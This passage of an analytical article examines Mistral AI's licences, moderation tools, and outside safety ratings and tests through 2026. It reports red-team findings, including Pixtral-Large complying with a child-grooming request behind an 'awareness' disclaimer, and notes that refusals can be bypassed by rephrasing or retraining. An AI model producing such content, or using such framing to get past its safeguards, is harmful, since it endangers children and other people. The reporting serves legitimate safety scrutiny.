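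The Research License is stricter still. It excludes anything an employee does with the model as part of daily work, even an unpaid trial, and it limits what people may do with the outputs. But it has no list of harmful uses, so a criminal who used Mistral Large 2 to write scam emails would breach it because he hoped to make money. A hobbyist who studied how to make a poison as private, non-commercial research might not breach it.

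Mistral returned to Apache 2.0 with Large 3, which Microsoft advertised to its cloud customers as fully open. Mistral dropped that licence again for Medium 3.5, as The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning and code into one* noted. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* says the model's modified MIT licence allows commercial use, with exceptions for companies with large revenue. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), a licence of the same name for a 2025 model, sets a revenue limit of $20 million a month and applies it to modified versions too.

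Large 4's licence has no revenue limit. Cornelißen explains that a company needs Mistral's permission only if it runs a business that gives outsiders access to a model and meaningful control over what goes into it. Other companies may use and modify Large 4 and sell products based on it, and anyone who passes on the weights only has to include the licence notice. The boundary is vague for products in which customers can write almost any prompt, but this only makes it unclear who needs a commercial agreement with Mistral.

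None of these five licences has rules against particular harmful uses. Mistral chose to leave them out, whereas Meta attached an acceptable use policy to its Llama licences. A similar clause would do little to stop a determined attacker, because Mistral couldn't see or easily identify them. It might still influence companies with lawyers and reputations, and it would give Mistral grounds to act against a business that openly sold a harmful version of its model. But a standard licence is easier for companies to adopt, and a ban as vague as the usage policy's bullet on warfare and infrastructure could put off legitimate users without making anyone safer.

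### How moderation developed

The licence has no rules on harmful use, so the remaining protection is whatever Mistral builds into a model or offers alongside it. When Mistral released Mistral 7B in September 2023, it acknowledged that the version trained to follow instructions had no moderation mechanism, and said it wanted to work with the community on guardrails. Paul Röttger, who tests the safety of language models, wrote that he was shocked by how readily the model answered malicious requests. The news site 404 Media reported that it gave detailed instructions for murder. Mistral could not recall the weights because it had distributed them by torrent, which shares files between users' computers.

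Mistral's first remedy was a safety prompt, a short text placed before the conversation that tells the model to be careful and avoid harmful content. *Mistral 7B* (2023) reports that the model refused all 175 harmful requests in a test when given the prompt. The prompt also made the model slightly less useful. Its score on MT-Bench, which rates a chatbot's answers out of ten, fell from 6.84 to 6.58. A similar prompt written for Meta's Llama 2 lowered the score to 6.38.

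A perfect result on 175 requests is encouraging, but the test was small and the prompt was optional. A business can add the prompt to its website's chatbot, where visitors cannot remove it, but someone who downloads the model to do harm will leave it out.

The developers also asked the model to classify requests as acceptable or not. Of the requests it labeled acceptable, 99.4% were acceptable, and it correctly labeled 95.6% of all acceptable requests. The unacceptable categories included unqualified legal, medical and financial advice, so the idea behind the usage policy's professional advice clause dates to at least 2023.

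In November 2024 Mistral released a moderation API that gives developers the classifier it uses for Le Chat. The classifier's nine categories only partly match the usage policy. Hate, violence, self-harm and privacy have close equivalents in the policy, and health, finance and law correspond to its advice clause. There is no category for misinformation. The sexual content category is broader than the policy, which bans child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent but not sexual content in general. A developer who blocked everything the classifier flagged would therefore block some permitted content and still miss some that the policy forbids.

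ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card* (2026) reports that Mistral still offered moderation as a separate API function. People who run the models themselves can add it or use another filter, but the licences do not require either. In *Model weights*, Mistral AI said its open models were "not tuned for safety" because it wanted users to test and refine moderation for their own purposes.

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* describes a change in Large 4, which has guardrails inside the model that distinguish defensive security work from attacks. When the company tested the cyber-related requests in three public test sets, Large 4 refused 96.6% on average, compared with 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both Chinese open models. Because these guardrails come with the weights, they also protect against a casual user who downloads the model and tries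 a malicious request.

The model's safeguards are weaker against a skilled attacker, who can rephrase a request until it works or retrain the model to stop refusing, which the licence permits. According to Cornelißen, Mistral has acknowledged that Large 4 could make attacks on other people's systems easier, and plans to strengthen its safeguards over the coming months. Mistral can apply the improvements to all its API customers at once, but people who run the October weights will get them only if they install a newer version.

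## How outside raters judged Mistral's safety documents

Between 2024 and 2026, three groups of outside raters gave Mistral very low marks, largely because it had published so little for them to assess. Raters have looked for what developers call a safety framework, a document in which a developer sets limits for itself. It describes which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Mistral's contracts, by contrast, mostly limit what its customers may do.

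### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies risk management, published its first ratings of AI companies in October 2024. Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, reports that SaferAI assessed how each company tested its models for flaws, modelled the ways they could cause harm, and reduced those risks. Anthropic scored highest of the six companies with 2.2 out of 5, which SaferAI called "moderate". SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral "very weak". Elon Musk's xAI came last with 0.

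Chow doesn't give Mistral's score or the reasons for its rating. The label covered a fairly wide range of scores, since MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) puts Meta's 2024 score at 14%. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said xAI got its zero because it had published almost nothing on risk management. Mistral probably got its rating for a similar reason.

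In 2024, SaferAI considered everything a company made public, including research papers, but in its July 2025 round it scored only safety frameworks, against 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic came first again, with 35%. In December, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied 65 criteria to twelve frameworks. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

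Mistral had no published framework, so it was not among the twelve, and SaferAI had nothing of Mistral's to score in July. Oddly, the new method ranked Cohere, a Canadian developer that also sells to businesses, last for the framework it had published but gave Mistral no score. Mistral's disappearance from the rankings therefore does not indicate that it had improved.

Publishing a framework also doesn't guarantee good conduct. xAI published one after scoring zero and scored 16% in the December study, but Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 without the test results it had promised to share. They also point out that they checked whether a company had made a commitment, not how good the commitment was. A company could score well for having a danger threshold even if it set that threshold far too high. A low score is easier to interpret, because it means the company has made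 few public commitments that outsiders can hold it to.

### The promise made at Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Mistral signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and governments. The signatories promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. They agreed to assess those risks in their most capable models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how they would stay below them. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they couldn't.

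That summit took place in Paris, Mistral's home city, and Mistral missed the deadline. Stelling and colleagues list it with Inflection AI, Zhipu AI and three other companies that had committed to publishing a framework but had not done so. The Seoul commitments carry no penalty, so missing the deadline harmed only Mistral's reputation.

Mistral could have met the letter of its promise with a fairly vague document, since the companies that did produce frameworks set a low standard. Naver and Magic, neither among the largest companies in the field, scored 10% and 11% with theirs. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider".

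### What the EU code requires

Mistral made a second promise in 2025, when it signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

A signatory with such a model must write a framework that explains how it will identify and measure risks, what level of risk it will accept, which safeguards it will use, and who is responsible. It must consider at least four dangers:

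- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- large-scale manipulation of people.

It must also write a report on each model, which describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and justifies the decision to release it.

This is far more demanding than anything in Mistral's usage policy. But the framework and the reports go to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, and the company has to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

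Mistral could therefore comply with the code without outsiders seeing the result. It could also have no duty under the safety chapter if none of its models carries systemic risk. Outsiders could not determine whether Mistral Medium 3, its 2025 model, carries such risk, because Mistral did not disclose how much computing it had used for training. But its contracts have special rules for models with systemic risk, which suggests that it has or expects to have such a model.

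The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June, still found no published framework from Mistral. When Mistral released Large 4 that October, it published refusal rates for requests related to cyberattacks. These are useful test results for one of the code's four dangers, but outsiders cannot tell from them what result would have stopped the release.

### Stanford's transparency index

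Mistral's largest recorded drop in an outside rating was in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile. The index gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that Mistral's score fell from 55 in May 2024 to 18 in December 2025, while the average fell from 58 to about 41. Only xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lower, with 14 each.

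Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers replaced many of the indicators. In 2024 they assessed Mistral 7B, which anyone could download, but in 2025 they assessed Medium 3, whose weights Mistral did not release. They also had to compile Mistral's 2025 report from public sources, whereas companies had submitted their own reports in 2024. Companies that write their own reports tend to score much higher.

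This only partly explains Mistral's low score, because the researchers also compiled the reports for Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and all three landed in the middle group, which averaged 36. Mistral got none of the 34 points for information about training data, computing and other inputs. Those points matter for copyright and the environment but less for misuse.

Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives the reasoning behind each point. The items closest to safety show a clear pattern.

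| Information about Medium 3 | Point? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Yes | The terms list them |
| Methods of enforcement | Yes | The terms describe automated monitoring |
| Enforcement figures | No | Mistral published none |
| Risks considered during development | No | The categories of its moderation tool did not count |
| Results of risk tests | No | Mistral published none |
| Outside testers before release | No | Mistral named none |
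| Effect of safety training | No | Mistral published no results |
| Thresholds for delaying a release | No | Mistral published none |
| Rewards for reporting flaws in the model | Yes | The terms ban such testing, so there is clearly no scheme |

About half of Mistral's 18 points rest mainly on its terms of service, which outside raters credited for their rules on users rather than for evidence about the model.

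Some of those points also make Mistral look better than it should. The index rewards clear disclosure, even when a company discloses that it does nothing. Mistral earned three points because its ban on security testing made clear that it had no reward scheme for finding flaws, no process for reporting them and no legal protection for researchers who look for them. A fourth point, for ways to detect machine-generated content, looks like a mistake. The clause that Stanford CRFM cites is about watermarks in Mistral's unpublished weights, and those watermarks do not help anyone recognise text the model wrote.

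The index gave Mistral one more point for signing the Seoul commitments and the EU code, even though Mistral had not published the framework it promised at Seoul.

### Last place in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, ranked Mistral last of nine companies in July 2026. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points. Mistral averaged 0.33, with an F in five areas and a D- for information sharing, where it got credit for signing the Seoul commitments and the EU code. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+.

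The experts recommended that Mistral publish a framework, improve its weak results on safety benchmarks, and engage seriously with the most extreme risks. The Future of Life Institute describes Mistral as the most dismissive of the nine companies about the dangers of advanced AI. Like Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, which would have let it describe practices it had not published.

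This grade does not independently confirm SaferAI's, because the institute based its framework criteria on SaferAI's and used SaferAI's evidence. The investor Jaan Tallinn also co-founded the institute and is one of SaferAI's main funders. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the experts are prominent voices on the dangers of advanced AI. A panel with other views might have put less weight on extreme risks, but it would still have found no framework.

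The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. Some of its experts found "not much to evaluate" in Mistral's governance, while others counted the lack of reports of retaliation against whistleblowers in Mistral's favour, so both groups based their judgments on an absence of evidence.

According to the institute, the companies at the top, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Outsiders could see this only because those companies had put the promises in writing.

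### Tests of the models

Tests of the models avoid some of these problems because they measure how a model responds to requests for prohibited content. Their results for Mistral are mixed.

The worst assessment came in May 2025 from Enkrypt AI, which sells security products for AI. Its *Multimodal Red Teaming Report* (2025) covers Pixtral-Large and Pixtral-12b, two Mistral models that interpret images. The report rates the risk that they produce content related to child sexual exploitation as "very high", and gives the same rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to a Euronews (2025) headline, Mistral's models were 60 times more prone than OpenAI's to generate child exploitation content.

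That ratio needs some care, because even a moderate failure rate looks enormous beside a rival's near-zero rate, and because Enkrypt AI has a commercial interest in alarming results. But the basic finding does not depend on the ratio. Euronews describes a case in which Pixtral-Large complied with a request about the grooming of a child, adding that the material was only for awareness and prevention. It complied even though Mistral's contracts treat child abuse material more severely than anything else.

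Mistral replied that it had a "zero tolerance policy on child safety", was working with Thorn on this kind of testing, and would examine the results. In its child-safety pledge, Mistral also mentions phased release as one way to assess the models it hosts. Mistral doesn't commit in either the reply or the pledge to a failure rate above which it would hold a model back. A good safety framework would set such a limit.

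In June 2026 a benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language tested how well 60 AI systems resist Russian disinformation. Miller (2026), in *Mistral AI Faces Challenges in Propaganda Resistance Ratings*, reports that all four Mistral models scored below 40% and that the best ranked 47th. The usage policy can do little about this weakness, because a user who asks an honest question and gets propaganda in reply has broken no rule. Mistral's moderation classifier is not designed to catch the answer either, as it has no category for misinformation.

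Two older models did better. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, gave both its second-highest grade of five, "Very Good". Its *Mistralai Mistral Large 2402* covers a February 2024 model tested in English, and its *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* covers a November 2024 model tested in French with a filter on its answers.

The grade is less reassuring than it sounds, because in the French test's category for child sexual exploitation, "Very Good" covers any rate of unsafe answers between 0.1% and 13.8%. MLCommons also used standard prompts, whereas Enkrypt AI set out to make the models fail. The results are therefore compatible, since Mistral's models may handle most plain requests well, especially behind a filter, and still produce unsafe answers when someone tries hard to get them.

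The Future of Life Institute also looked at results from four public sets of safety tests and found that Mistral and DeepSeek did much worse than the other companies. These results are harder for Mistral to dismiss than its missing paperwork.

### Mistral's defence

Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-source developers. It argued that because its models have open weights, businesses can decide how to deploy them and add the safety controls they need. It also warned against letting "a handful of companies" decide in private what is safe for everyone else, and said open models are a check on that power because outsiders can examine them.

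There is a good argument for letting the company that builds an application set its limits, because that company knows its users. A poison control centre needs a model that will discuss overdoses in detail, and a homework app for children does not. A single set of limits built into the model will be wrong for at least one of them. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued similarly in 2023, during negotiations over the EU AI Act, that the law should focus on the safety of products rather than the models inside them. Companies responsible for safe products would then have a reason to choose safe models.

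This works well when a hospital or a bank runs the model, but badly when the person running it wants to do harm, because there is no responsible business in between. Safety frameworks mostly deal with the second case, and with models that escape their developers' control.

Mistral's best answer to the second case is that its models have added little to the danger. For much of this period they were less capable than the leading American models, and attackers could also use strong open models from China. The Future of Life Institute's selection rules fit this view, since they reserve a place for at least one European company whatever its rank. The argument was strong in 2024 but is weaker for Large 4, which Mistral acknowledges could make cyberattacks easier.

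Mistral is also right that open weights allow scrutiny that closed models do not, since anyone can test a downloaded model's safeguards without asking permission or breaking Mistral's terms. The complaint about unfair treatment has some merit too. One of the institute's 37 indicators is whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard once the weights are public.

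But openness does not explain the missing documents. Outsiders can use the weights to study how a model behaves, but they can't learn from them which tests Mistral ran before release or what result would have changed its decision to release the model. IBM, whose flagship model is open, scored 95 on the transparency index. NVIDIA and Meta have released open models and published safety frameworks. And Medium 3, the model behind Mistral's score of 18, was not open.

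A framework would not force Mistral to accept its critics' view of the risks, either. In its own framework, Cohere explains that it leaves out some of the most extreme risks, such as AI systems that copy themselves, because it considers the research on them too immature. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere the lowest score of the twelve, but its reasons are public, so anyone can argue with them. Mistral could keep its promise from Seoul by defending its own doubts in the same way.
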